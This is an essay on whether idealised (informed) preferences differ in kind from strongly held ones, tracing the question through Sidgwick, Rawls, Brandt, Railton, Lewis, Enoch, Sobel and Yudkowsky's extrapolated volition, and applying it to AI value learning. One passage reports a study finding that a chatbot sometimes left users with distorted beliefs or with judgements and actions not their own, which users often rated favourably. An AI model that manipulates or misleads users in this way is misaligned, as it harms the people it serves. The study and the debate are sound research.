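# Whether idealised preferences differ in kind from strongly held preferences

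## What the question asks

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, and it shows in what the person chooses, says or feels. Philosophers who study well-being have long distinguished people's actual preferences from their idealised preferences, which are those they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Several influential theories hold that idealised preferences, not actual ones, determine what is good for a person. An old objection is that an idealised preference, like a very strong one, is still only a preference. Designers of AI systems that learn what people want now face the same dispute.

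In the standard example, a thirsty person badly wants to drink from a glass that she believes holds water, but it holds bleach. If she knew that, she would want just as badly to leave it alone. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, began with a version in which the liquid is poison, and added other cases. In one of them, a philosopher who wants to become a lifeguard would want this less after learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Information can therefore change the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

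Suppose someone likes tea slightly more than coffee. She has drunk both for years, she knows what they cost and how caffeine affects her, and nothing else she could learn would change the ranking. She would also give up very little to get tea, and if the café is out of it, she has coffee and forgets about it.

The strength of a preference is how much more a person wants one option than another, given what she believes now. An idealised preference is the one she would have under stated better conditions, such as full information and careful reasoning. The conditions need to be stated because full information alone might produce a different preference from full information plus a good night's sleep. Idealised preferences also vary in strength, so a preference can be both idealised and strong. For example, someone who knew that her glass contained bleach would very strongly prefer not to drink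 it.

Crossing the two measurements gives four cases, and each is easy to fill.

| | Further facts would reverse it | Further facts would leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Wanting to drink from a glass that holds bleach | Wanting to drink from a glass that does hold water |
| **Weak** | Mildly preferring the left-hand biscuit, which contains nuts the person is allergic to | Mildly preferring tea to coffee |

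The preferences in the right-hand column are both actual and idealised, because the person has them now and would keep them. Idealised preferences therefore overlap with ordinary ones and do not always compete with them. The two differ only in the left-hand column, and they conflict most sharply in the top row.

### Three ways to differ in kind

The claim that idealised and strong preferences "differ in kind" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to argue for one and then conclude another.

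Idealised and strongly held preferences are defined differently, so different facts determine whether a preference is idealised and whether it is strong. A preference can therefore be either one without the other, as the table establishes. The wish to drink the bleach is strong but would disappear if the person knew the facts, while the liking for tea is weak but would remain. No survey or experiment could overturn the point, since it requires only that such cases be possible, however many there are. It is a mistake to define an idealised preference as a very strong one.

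If idealised and strongly held preferences differ psychologically, they are different sorts of mental state, rather than one sort that varies in degree. The table doesn't help settle this, and the glass is, if anything, weak evidence against a difference. The drinker has no present wish to refuse the glass. Her idealised preference is a fact about what she would want, and if somebody told her what was in the glass, she would feel an ordinary aversion to it.

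A psychological difference is more likely to exist among attitudes that people already hold. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort human preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They draw on a wide literature in psychology and economics to argue that these layers coexist and can conflict. But the layers don't correspond to how well informed a person is. A smoker who knows everything about cigarettes can want one and also want to be someone who doesn't smoke. So this account could be entirely correct without idealised preferences being a distinct kind of state.

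Finally, a difference in authority means that one of the two gives a reason to act, or settles what is good, in a way that the other does not. Most people who care about the question want to know whether there is a difference of this sort. In one epigraph to the essay collection *Preferences*, John Rawls denies that desires, however intense, are by themselves reasons in matters of justice, just as the strength of a conviction is no argument for its truth. In another, William James holds that any creature's demand, however slight, ought to be satisfied unless another creature's demand conflicts with it.

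If Rawls is right, moving a preference from the weak row of the table to the strong row does not strengthen its claim on anyone, at least in matters of justice. Moving it from the left column to the right may not strengthen its claim either, because a preference could survive knowledge of every fact and still be trivial or cruel. The table shows how information would affect a preference, but whether that effect matters is a separate question.

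### Subhan and Obert

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, presented the objection in his 2008 dialogue *Is Morality Preference?*. One of its two speakers, Subhan, argues that there is no reason to talk about a morality distinct from what people want. The other, Obert, thinks that "I want some of that pie" and "it is right that I should get some of that pie" are very different statements. Subhan grants that the wish to eat the pie and the wish to feed the hungry may come from different emotions, but insists that both are desires.

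Subhan argues that much apparent moral change is factual learning. A person who favoured communism and then studied Russian history may still want the same end, a higher standard of living, and have dropped only a bad means to it. The drinker in the glass example likewise wants water throughout, and the facts change only her view of how to get it.

Obert presses Subhan on deeper changes, and Subhan replies by supposing that a person's mind is working towards a set of "ideal wants", using its own rules to revise its current wants. He thinks this is psychologically unrealistic but is willing to allow it. He argues that the ideals, the rules and the computing would all still be the person's own, just as a liking for pepperoni is the person's own taste in pizza, even if they don't discover it until they have tried many toppings.

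In the pizza comparison, a person can be wrong about which topping she would like best, so her favourite and her current order are different things. Subhan therefore accepts that ideal and current wants differ in definition, but he denies that ideal wants get their standing from anything outside the person who has them. The philosopher David Enoch had already raised a related challenge in 2005, asking what reason anyone has to idealise if wants are what count.

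Obert complains that whatever his mind does, Subhan can relabel it a "still-more-modified 'want'", and he asks why a brain shouldn't compute duties as well as desires. The complaint has some force. If every process that can move a person to act counts as wanting, then calling an idealised preference "only a want" rules nothing out, so it is no argument against the idea that some wants have more authority than others. But Obert has not shown that any do. When Subhan asks him how a duty differs from a desire, he answers that a duty is something a person must do whether they want to or not, which restates the distinction without explaining it.

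The sequel, *Is Morality Given?*, carries a disclaimer that neither speaker represents the author's position. Obert says that if a pill made him prefer murder, murder would still be wrong. Subhan imagines aliens who evolved as cannibals, enjoy killing, and would still think it harmless fun after hearing every fact and argument. In the table's terms, their taste for killing is strong and survives information. If Obert is right that they are mistaken, then surviving information is not enough to make a preference right.

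However, Obert asks for a lot in wanting a standard that no change to a mind could alter. An idealised preference cannot provide one, because it always starts from a particular mind. Someone who has swallowed the pill may well still want to murder after becoming better informed. The dialogues are also about what is morally right, while most theories of idealised preference are about what is good for the person who has the preference. Killing could be good for the aliens and still be wrong. So the cannibals are a problem for anyone who bases all of morality on informed wants, but much less of a problem for someone who claims only that the thirsty person is better off without the bleach.

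### Why a designer has to take a side

Philosophers can leave the matter open. A machine that fetches drinks cannot, because it will either hand over the glass or not.

Value learning is any procedure by which a machine infers what people want or value from their choices, ratings or words. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, works from observed behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that it assumes the person being observed acts close to optimally. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach without knowing what is in it does not, and an observer who assumed that she knew would conclude that she likes bleach.

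Predicting a person's choices more accurately does not help with this problem. In a comment under an essay that crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky pointed out that an accurate model of the person will predict that she drinks the bleach, but people would want the machine to give her water. His remedy was to separate her values from her beliefs, replace her beliefs with the machine's more accurate ones, and run the decision again. This is the core of the proposal he calls extrapolated volition.

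Telling her the facts easily resolves the case as described. Once she knows them, her actual preference and her informed one agree, and the machine can act on both. The conflict remains when the facts take too long to explain, when she doesn't want to hear them, or when they only come to light after she has acted.

Much research on value learning does not address this choice. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values and that 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Both figures need some caution, because the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, and the sample is tilted towards work that uses preferences. It was built outward from four well-known papers, three of them about training models on human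 preferences or feedback. Even so, researchers who don't specify which preferences they mean will usually end up using whatever people express when asked.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes a related criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training a model on people's judgements of its output. The method treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. Recording depth would improve the method, but it would not help with the glass, because the drinker's ignorance has nothing to do with how deeply she wants to drink.

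Cases similar to the glass occur in ordinary use of chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not their own, or with actions out of line with their values. The most common severe type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got a thumbs up more often than average.

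Approval fell well below average where there were signs that users had later acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The drop partly reflects how the researchers identified these conversations, which was often by users' expressions of regret. The researchers also did not follow the same users from first approval to later regret. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that people who press the feedback buttons may not be typical users.

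The exception was users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, but still rated their conversations above average. They are like the drinker who has not yet been told about the bleach. A designer who relies on complaints will learn which messages people regret, but not which false beliefs they still hold.

The problem carries over into training. Developers train other models using a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which output people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts written to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement. Choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on how often such responses occurred. The reward model did not favour them the way users apparently did, but using its scores did not reliably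 prevent them either.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, partly favours informed preference. It lists a user's immediate desires separately from their final goals and their wellbeing, and it counts reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it, and relying on Claude is then fine. It also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is ambiguous. The caution is sensible, because a machine that acts on a wrong guess about someone's informed preference gives her neither what she asked for nor what she would have wanted.

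A designer can take a side in this practical way without adopting a theory of what makes things good. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* separates the view that satisfying preferences constitutes a person's welfare from the view that preferences are only evidence of it. crazy88 and their co-author draw a similar distinction for machines between a definition of value, which has to give the right answer in every case, and a method for finding out what someone values, which only has to be accurate enough for the job. A designer who treats informed preferences as evidence can give them less weight when it is uncertain what they are, and fall back on what the person is asking for.

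## Theories that define value by idealised preference

A designer may treat informed preferences as evidence of what is good for someone, but most of the philosophers who developed the idea wanted to use it to define a person's good. Full-information accounts define a person's good by what the person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. These accounts differ in the other conditions they add, most of which address kinds of mistake that knowledge alone would not correct.

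### Foresight, plans and clear heads

The idea goes back at least to 1874, when the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, took up Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. One difficulty is that people knowingly want things that are bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. Sidgwick thought the drinker foresees the after-effects but doesn't feel them in advance, so the thought of them does too little to weaken the desire. A desire can also be too weak to reflect how good its object seems. A prudent man learns to curb his wish for fine weather or fame when he can do nothing to get them, but he doesn't think them any less good.

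Sidgwick judged a thing's goodness by how strongly a man would desire it if he thought it attainable and had a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what having it would be like. The emotional forecast corrects for desires such as the desire for champagne that a man knows will disagree with him. The assumption that the thing is attainable corrects for people's tendency to suppress desires for good things they can't control, such as fine weather. Under these conditions people would desire things "with strength proportioned to the degree of desirability". The strength of a desire would then measure the goodness of its object, though it is a poor guide in ordinary life.

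Sidgwick added that a man must make the judgement in the present, because one who never regrets a choice may still have chosen badly. Some ways of living change what people want, so he may die content with the life of a pig when he might have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and fully imagined them.

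Sidgwick pointed out that this definition involves only actual or hypothetical facts and no separate judgement of value. He thought it admissible, but following Joseph Butler, he found it closer to common sense to treat the calm desire for one's own good as authoritative, so that it carries an implicit dictate of reason whenever another desire conflicts with it. On the purely factual version, an informed desire determines what is good for a man but does not require him to pursue it. Butler's version adds that requirement, which comes from reason and not from foresight. Sidgwick needed a difference in authority, and he did not think that information alone would provide one.

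In 1971, John Rawls applied the test to whole plans of life. In the passage that crazy88 and their co-author quote, a person's good is the plan they would choose after thinking carefully, with all the relevant facts, about what it would be like to live out each alternative. Considering whole plans reveals mistakes that considering single wants would miss. Someone might still want both to train as a surgeon and to spend their twenties at sea after learning every fact about surgery and sailing, but no life has room for both. They then have to judge how much each matters to them, so the strength of their preferences still matters in choosing a plan. Since Rawls also denied that intense desires are by themselves reasons in matters of justice, he needed idealised preferences to have authority only over the person's own good, not over what other people owe them.

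In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, which he described, in words that Murphy (1999) quotes, as the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information". A desire is rational if it would survive the process or be produced by it, and irrational if it cannot coexist with clear and repeated judgements about established facts. Repetition matters because a man who vividly pictures the morning after every time he reaches for the champagne may eventually stop reaching for it, even if hearing the facts once had no effect. As Rosati (1995) notes in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Brandt required only the information that is available. The same desire could therefore pass the test in 1979 and fail it after a later discovery. A craving that no information could change would count as rational,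 however much trouble it caused.

Brandt's test identifies which desires survive cognitive psychotherapy, but a person with several surviving desires still has to weigh them. In one of his examples, Brandt recommends that a Harvard professor considering a job in Los Angeles ask whether he would prefer it after such therapy. The answer depends on the relative strength of his remaining desires. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, uses the example to show that Brandt expected the answer to settle what to desire, choose and pursue. Brandt therefore needed informed desires to give people reasons, as well as to fit a definition.

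The economist John Harsanyi gave the most compact version in 1982, in a passage that crazy88 and their co-author also quote. He defined a person's rational wants as what that person would prefer if they knew every relevant fact, always reasoned carefully, and were in the state of mind best suited to choosing rationally. The last condition, which excludes moods such as panic or rage, is the hardest to state without circularity, because describing the right state of mind as the one in which people choose well assumes what the definition is meant to explain.

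Harsanyi was a utilitarian, so the strength of preferences matters more in his theory than in the others. A utilitarian adds up different people's preferences, and Harsanyi had to count how strongly each person would want something once informed. He needed informed preferences to have enough authority to replace actual preferences in the sum.

### Asking the informed self for advice

These definitions share a problem, because improving a person also changes what the person needs. Suppose someone wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the times would be good for her. As crazy88 and their co-author point out, a fully informed version of her already knows the times and doesn't want to look them up. If her good were whatever that informed version wants for itself, looking up the times would have no value for her. The same goes for maps, lessons, medical tests and anything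 else people need because they don't know everything.

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoided the problem by asking a different question. He imagined A+, a version of an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about the laws of nature and about A's own constitution, circumstances and history. Railton asked what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition. A+ knows the film times, but he also knows that A doesn't, so he would want A to look them up. Railton made the same point about knowledge in general. A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, since there is none left to get, but he would want to want more if he were back in A's place.

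Rosati named these theories after the ideal adviser, a fully informed version of a person. They hold that what this adviser wants for the actual person determines what is good for that person. In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) describes such a theory as holding that to ask what is good for a person is to ask what their ideal adviser would have them pursue. Rosati, David Sobel and Loeb all argue against these theories, partly because they doubt that each person has a single adviser with consistent advice.

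Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Lonnie-Plus, his idealised self, knows this and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus would want to want them if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least to act in a way that would satisfy such a want.

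Railton holds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts behind Lonnie-Plus's wish, not because of the wish itself. These facts include Lonnie's dehydration, his tastes, his ability to acquire new ones and the effects of different drinks. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a perfectly informed physicist, who might assign a one-in-five probability to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. She would do so because the objective chance is one in five, and her judgement would not make it so. Similarly, Lonnie's interest explains the informed wish, not the other way round.

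If this is right, the objection that an informed wish is only another wish is misdirected, because Railton never rested the goodness of the fluids on the wish alone. But this reply is incomplete, because even if the wish does not make the fluids good, Railton still uses it to pick out the facts that do. Many facts about Lonnie have nothing to do with his good, and the ones that count are those that would lead A+ to want something for him.

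Strength enters Railton's account in two ways. First, A+'s views about what to want in A's place give a ranking of A's possible interests. This ranking shows what is better or worse for A and how closely his actual wants match it. Second, A's present cravings are among the facts that A+ considers, though they do not count in the ranking just because he has them. If Lonnie hated clear fluids enough, a sensible adviser might look for something else.

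Railton claims less authority for the result than Brandt did. He thinks that if people became vividly convinced that their fully informed selves would not want them to want something, they would feel that this counted against pursuing it. He allows that the effect might be "merely psychological" and not a requirement of reason. He also accepts that some people may, by nature, need rather unappetising things to flourish. In such a case he would rather call the end morally bad, or philistine, than deny that it is good for the person.

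### The music festival

Recent criticism has concentrated on interests that serve no further interest. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because they restore his health, and it is easy to guess that he wants to be healthy. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (*Organon F*), Zhuang (2025) describes a harder case, in which David, like Lonnie, is miserable in a foreign country. He feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If listening to music is good for him in itself, it is hard to see how anybody could tell that idealised David would want him to go.

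Zhuang considers three answers and finds each unsatisfactory. The first is that nobody can tell without already knowing that music is good for David. The account then seems to rest on what David thinks good, which is circular. The second is that observers can work it out from what David likes now. But then his good depends on his present state of mind rather than being an independent fact, and the method would fail for someone who has never heard music and would love it. The third is that observers can work it out from what David would enjoy after idealisation. But that describes the pleasures of a different David, and gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, no reason to go.

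The best reply available to Railton is that the uranium had its chance of decaying before any physicist could calculate it, and David can likewise have an interest in music that nobody is in a position to predict. The definition isn't circular either, because A+ only has to report what he would want David to want, without first judging what is good for David. Zhuang anticipates part of this reply and answers that the account still contains unexplained personal desires. It does, but so must any definition of someone's good in terms of desire. The definition would be circular if it contained a hidden use of "good", and Zhuang doesn't show that it does.

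The worry about independence assumes a stricter standard than Railton's. He requires that a person's interests not depend on what anyone believes about them, but he allows them to depend on the person's psychology. He lists both existing tastes and the capacity for new ones among the facts about Lonnie. An unused capacity to love music would belong on David's list.

The step that dealt with the film times also deals with the idealised music fan, because A+ has to say what he would want if he were in David's actual condition. If David would feel nothing the whole time he was there, A+ would know that and would not want him to go. If David would be enchanted after twenty minutes, it is much less strange to say that going would be good for him, even though he feels nothing about it now.

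Railton can also explain how people discover their interests. When Lonnie happens to drink a few bottles of lukewarm 7-Up and feels better, he starts looking for similar drinks on later trips, without learning about dehydration. People discover a taste for music in much the same way. Railton stresses that the process is unreliable and that many people never notice some of their most basic interests.

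This reply answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't fully answer Zhuang's complaint that the account lacks normative force. If David hears what A+ would want for him and doesn't care, Railton can say only that most people would care. He has no argument that David has made a mistake in reasoning. Zhuang wanted a stronger link between fact and reason.

### Valuing under ideal conditions

Other philosophers thought that value had to be tied more closely to motivation. Michael Smith set out the puzzle in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a 1989 symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston. Moral judgements look like beliefs, but they also seem to bring some motive to act. Motives involve desires, and a belief about the world differs from a desire to do something about it. Railton gives up the necessary link with motivation and accepts that a rational person may have no reason to obey a moral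 demand, but Smith wanted to keep the link. If thinking that something is right means thinking that one would favour it under suitable conditions, it is less surprising that the thought and the desire go together.

David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his contribution to the symposium, holds that something of the right sort to be a value is one if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. His ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. A person who admires monastic life from a brochure would have to imagine it thoroughly, including the cold mornings, before their attitude counted. The condition excludes attitudes that depend on a thin or secondhand picture. Someone could know every relevant fact and still not meet it because they had never dwelt on any of those facts.

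Lewis needed a psychological difference as well as differences in definition and authority, because he took valuing to be a separate attitude from ordinary desire, roughly a desire to desire. Idealised preferences are still not a separate kind of state, because people already value things, often in poor conditions. The acquaintance test separates the valuing done in good conditions from the rest.

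Lewis's formula gives only a yes or a no for each candidate, so it can't by itself determine how a person with several values should choose between them. Lewis used his theory of rational decision for that. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, in this theory, rational agents maximise expected value given their beliefs. Strength of preference therefore matters in Lewis's decision theory, though not in his formula.

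Lewis called his view "subjectivism with bells and whistles". He thought it came "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had been disposed differently, though he didn't think this quite followed.

### Extrapolated volition

In Yudkowsky's theory, a person's extrapolated volition is what their way of deciding would produce if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, lists Harsanyi's and Railton's theories among the most similar and gives an example. A friend asks for orange juice from the fridge. There is none, so you bring lemonade, because you think your friend would want it if they could see inside the fridge.

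Yudkowsky extends a person's thinking in three directions: knowledge, argument, and self-knowledge together with some increase in self-control. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. A campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes may believe that he acts from the goodness of his heart. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and might change his mind. Adding self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, which Arbital leaves open.

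Some things could change a person's mind without giving them a reason to change it, such as the rotating spiral patterns Arbital mentions, which might in effect hack a brain. The extrapolation therefore also includes the person's own standards for telling valid arguments from things that merely cause belief.

On Yudkowsky's reading, the word "right" as you use it now refers to one fixed function, the result of extrapolating your actual mind at this moment. Imagining a changed mind doesn't change the function. If a pill made you want to murder children and think it right, you would then want to do something other than what is right, in your current sense of the word. If what is right were simply whatever your extrapolated self would approve of, you might reason that the pill would make the murders right and so do no harm. Nearly everyone would reject that reasoning.

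Arbital compares judging what is right to counting. A pill that made you see seven apples where there are six would not add an apple to the table. When you count, your brain carries out a procedure, often with errors, but the correct answer doesn't depend on how well you perform it. If a trustworthy AI told you what number your brain would reach under ideal conditions, you would learn something true about the apples. In the same way, if it told you that after enough thought you would not want to eat cows, you would learn something about whether eating them is right.

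The fixed function partly provides the standard Obert wanted, since it explains why nobody should take the pill. It is less helpful once someone has taken it. The murderer now has a different mind, and when he says "right" he refers to a different function, under which his actions may well be right. By his own measure he makes no mistake, and the same is true of the cannibal aliens. Arbital accepts this, and gives the example of a machine that cares only about paperclips, which doesn't disagree with anyone about what is right but isn't trying to do it. The comparison with apples is weakest here, because people who count carefully all use the same procedure and reach the same number, whereas two people's moral functions might differ.

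The theory also faces an argument from G. E. Moore. If "good" meant what a person's extrapolated volition favours, it would be pointless to ask whether what it favours is good. The question seems sensible, so the two can't mean the same. Arbital replies that the identity doesn't have to be obvious, and that a person might need to consider many arguments before seeing it. This is a fair answer, since someone can understand multiplication and still sensibly ask whether 37 times 43 is 1,591. But it doesn't show that the identity holds, because the question could also seem open if the answer were no.

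Arbital's other reply is that people don't start out with a theory of what "right" means, but with feelings of rightness that they revise. The theory proposes the best candidate for what those feelings were about, and keeps most of what people believed about rightness: that they can be wrong about it, that they can learn more, and that pills don't alter it. Moore's test has less force against such a proposal than against a claim about what a word already means. The drawback, which Arbital admits, is that the proposal gives up the idea that a valid moral argument should be able to persuade anyone.

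On Yudkowsky's theory, idealised preferences must have much more authority than strongly held ones, because "right" is supposed to refer to the extrapolated result. The strength of current preferences still matters because extrapolation starts from everything the person currently values. Someone who values both happiness and justice has to care about each to some degree before any argument can shift the balance between them.

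### A target for machines

Yudkowsky first used the idea for an engineering purpose, proposing it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the initial aim for a very powerful AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and giving him box A would not really help him.

The full proposal extrapolates what humanity as a whole would wish if people knew more and thought faster. This covers Fred's mistake about the boxes as well as better ways of getting things people already want. The extrapolation should also reflect the people they wish they were. For example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so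 Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The extrapolation should also include people's influence on one another as they "grow up farther together", and the AI should act only where the results converge and agree.

This last step explicitly weighs idealised preferences partly by their strength. Yudkowsky rejects a simple majority vote, writing that a minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong, unmuddled one held by 10%. "Muddled" means self-contradictory, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered it and complain if not. Agreement counts for more when people back their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. He describes the variables involved as "quantitative, not qualitative".

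He measures how far an extrapolated wish is from a person by how hard it would be to explain the wish to them as they are now. The further away it is, the less it should count as a reason for doing something, though it can still count as a warning. If people's remote future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, that is a poor reason to fill present lives with it, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes that exist. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should stop or ask a programmer instead of guessing.

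Yudkowsky thinks that people extrapolating a friend's wishes should go no further than the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running others' lives. Yet Yudkowsky doesn't think a genie would be helping Fred if it warned him that a wish was fatal and then granted it on his orders. For this purpose, Yudkowsky needs idealised preferences to be defined differently from strongly held ones, so that the machine has something to compute, and to have enough authority to override a request in some cases. How much authority they have depends on how reliable the extrapolation is.

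His later comment under the essay by crazy88 and their co-author explains why he wanted something to compute. If a good chess move is defined as one that leads to a winning position against the opponent's best replies, a programmer has something to approximate, even though no computer could check every line. Telling the programmer that the program should make "good moves" would not help, even if we added that good moves are wise and well informed.

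In the glass of bleach example, the machine computes what the drinker herself would decide if she kept her values but had the machine's more accurate beliefs.

Suppose that drinking water is worth 10 to her, drinking bleach is worth −1,000, and leaving the glass alone is worth 0. She thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the glass holds bleach. The expected value of drinking is then 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, so the model predicts that she will drink. The machine has seen the bottle and puts the chance of bleach at 99 in 100. With that probability, the expected value of drinking is 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −989.9, so the model selects leaving the glass alone.

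Her actual preference for drinking has a strength of 8.99, and her idealised preference against it has a strength of 989.9. Both come from the same values and the same rule, applied to different beliefs. In a model like this, the two preferences are defined differently but don't involve different kinds of mental state.

Swapping beliefs would not be enough for Fred, however, who might hate Steve even if he knew every fact about him. In cases like his, the machine would also have to run the model for longer, give it more accurate knowledge of itself, and possibly let it choose some changes to itself. Yudkowsky mentions all of these steps in his comment, and admits that values and beliefs may be hard to separate. A model that predicted human decisions accurately would be very messy, and just replacing its beliefs with better ones might not produce a consistent set of values.

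## The objection that an idealised preference is only another preference

Suppose a machine could work out exactly what the thirsty drinker would want if she knew what was in her glass. Someone could still ask why that should count for more than what she wants now. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, turned this question into an argument against a family of theories. One of them is subjectivism about a person's good, the view that something is good for a person because she has the right sort of favourable attitude towards it.

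In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) distinguishes attitudes that ground a person's good from attitudes that merely track it. A wine critic with perfect taste would like all and only the good wines, but few people think his liking them makes them good. Subjectivists think the right sort of wanting does make things good for the person who wants them.

Enoch's argument runs roughly as follows.

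1. People usually improve the conditions of an inquiry because there is a fact they might otherwise get wrong. Someone who wants to know the time makes sure that her watch has a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch.
2. If the reading on the watch made it that time, a flat battery would be no defect, because any reading would be correct.
3. Subjectivists hold that a person's response to something makes it good for her. They deny that the response detects a goodness that was there already.
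4. They therefore can't recommend informed responses on the ground that information helps people detect what is good.
5. So they need another reason to prefer informed responses to actual ones, and it has to fit with whatever drew them to subjectivism.
6. None of the reasons on offer fits, unless they are willing to revise the ordinary idea of value.

This leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. They can easily explain why actual wants should count, but if those wants determine what is good for people, drinking the bleach is good for the drinker. Informed wants are a better guide. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that they are always right, but he thinks only a believer in independent values can explain why anyone should consult them.

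The objection that an idealised preference is "only another preference" can mean that no preference, however well informed, could settle what is good. It can also mean that, if preferences do settle what is good, nobody has explained why the informed ones should take priority. Enoch makes the second objection. A subjectivist can answer it by comparing one preference with another, without having to show that preferences matter in the first place.

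### The answers Enoch considers

The simplest defence of informed wants is that they give the right answers. Enoch replies that many possible theories would give the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. He also suspects that subjectivists began with actual wants and turned to informed ones only because actual wants gave the wrong answers in some cases.

Sobel finds the suspicion surprising because critics of full-information accounts often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. Someone trying to rig a theory to produce answers they had already settled on would be unlikely to choose such an account. This is a good defence of the subjectivists' motives but a weaker defence of the theory, because everyone does know what an informed person would want in the bleach case, and cases like that persuade people to idealise.

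Lewis had offered a different answer, based on ordinary practice. People who wonder whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their wants most where they know the options well. For instance, most people think the best ice cream for someone is the one she likes most, and she can easily find out what each flavour is like.

Enoch accepts that people try to imagine options more fully, but he thinks this supports his side. He imagines a theorist who doesn't believe in God and who proposes that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it is. She points out that believers already trust prophets in good conditions. But believers do so because they think such prophets are best placed to discover what God requires, so their practice doesn't support a theorist who rejects that belief. Enoch thinks that people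 who try to imagine an option more fully are likewise trying to get an independent fact right.

The comparison works best for moral questions. It is much weaker for ice cream, because hardly anyone thinks a taster is trying to find out which flavour is better regardless of who eats it. A person's own good seems to lie between the two, and the prophet example doesn't show which it is closer to.

Enoch's last candidate is a revisionary view, on which the subjectivist admits that ordinary thinking about value assumes facts that don't exist, and proposes a replacement that keeps as much of that thinking as possible, including the habit of trusting informed preferences. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't count against this proposal, but its defender still has to show that ordinary thinking is mistaken and that the replacement is close enough to it to count as a revision.

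This is a large concession. Sobel says that Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Bernard Williams all offered their theories in this spirit. Yudkowsky's openly revisionary account of what "right" refers to seems to belong with them.

### Sobel's reason for wanting the facts

Sobel thinks that Enoch overlooked the reason subjectivists had for idealising preferences. Suppose researchers want to find out which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. They have her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure that she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can run the test double-blind, with no opinion about which flavour ought to win. These precautions help her learn what each flavour is like for her to eat, which is a fact that exists before the test but is not a fact about value.

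Sobel reasons in the same way about a person's good. If wanting something makes it good for her, she must want the thing itself. But people often have a false picture of a thing, and want what they picture. In one of his examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. In the ordinary sense she does want to marry him. But the marriage she wants is not one she could have with him, and people in her position later say that it wasn't what they "really" wanted. A want that she would form or keep if she understood the marriage accurately is more truly a want for it. Idealisation adds information so that the want matches its object.

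This explains why a subjectivist needn't require a person to know everything. The orbit of Neptune, for example, has no bearing on what ice cream is like. Lewis asked only for accurate imagination, and Williams only for the removal of false beliefs. Sobel takes this as a sign that they wanted only an accurate view of the option. Sobel mentions another possible defence, that a want shaped by all the facts is as rational as a want can be, but puts it aside because it doesn't seem to be what these philosophers had in mind.

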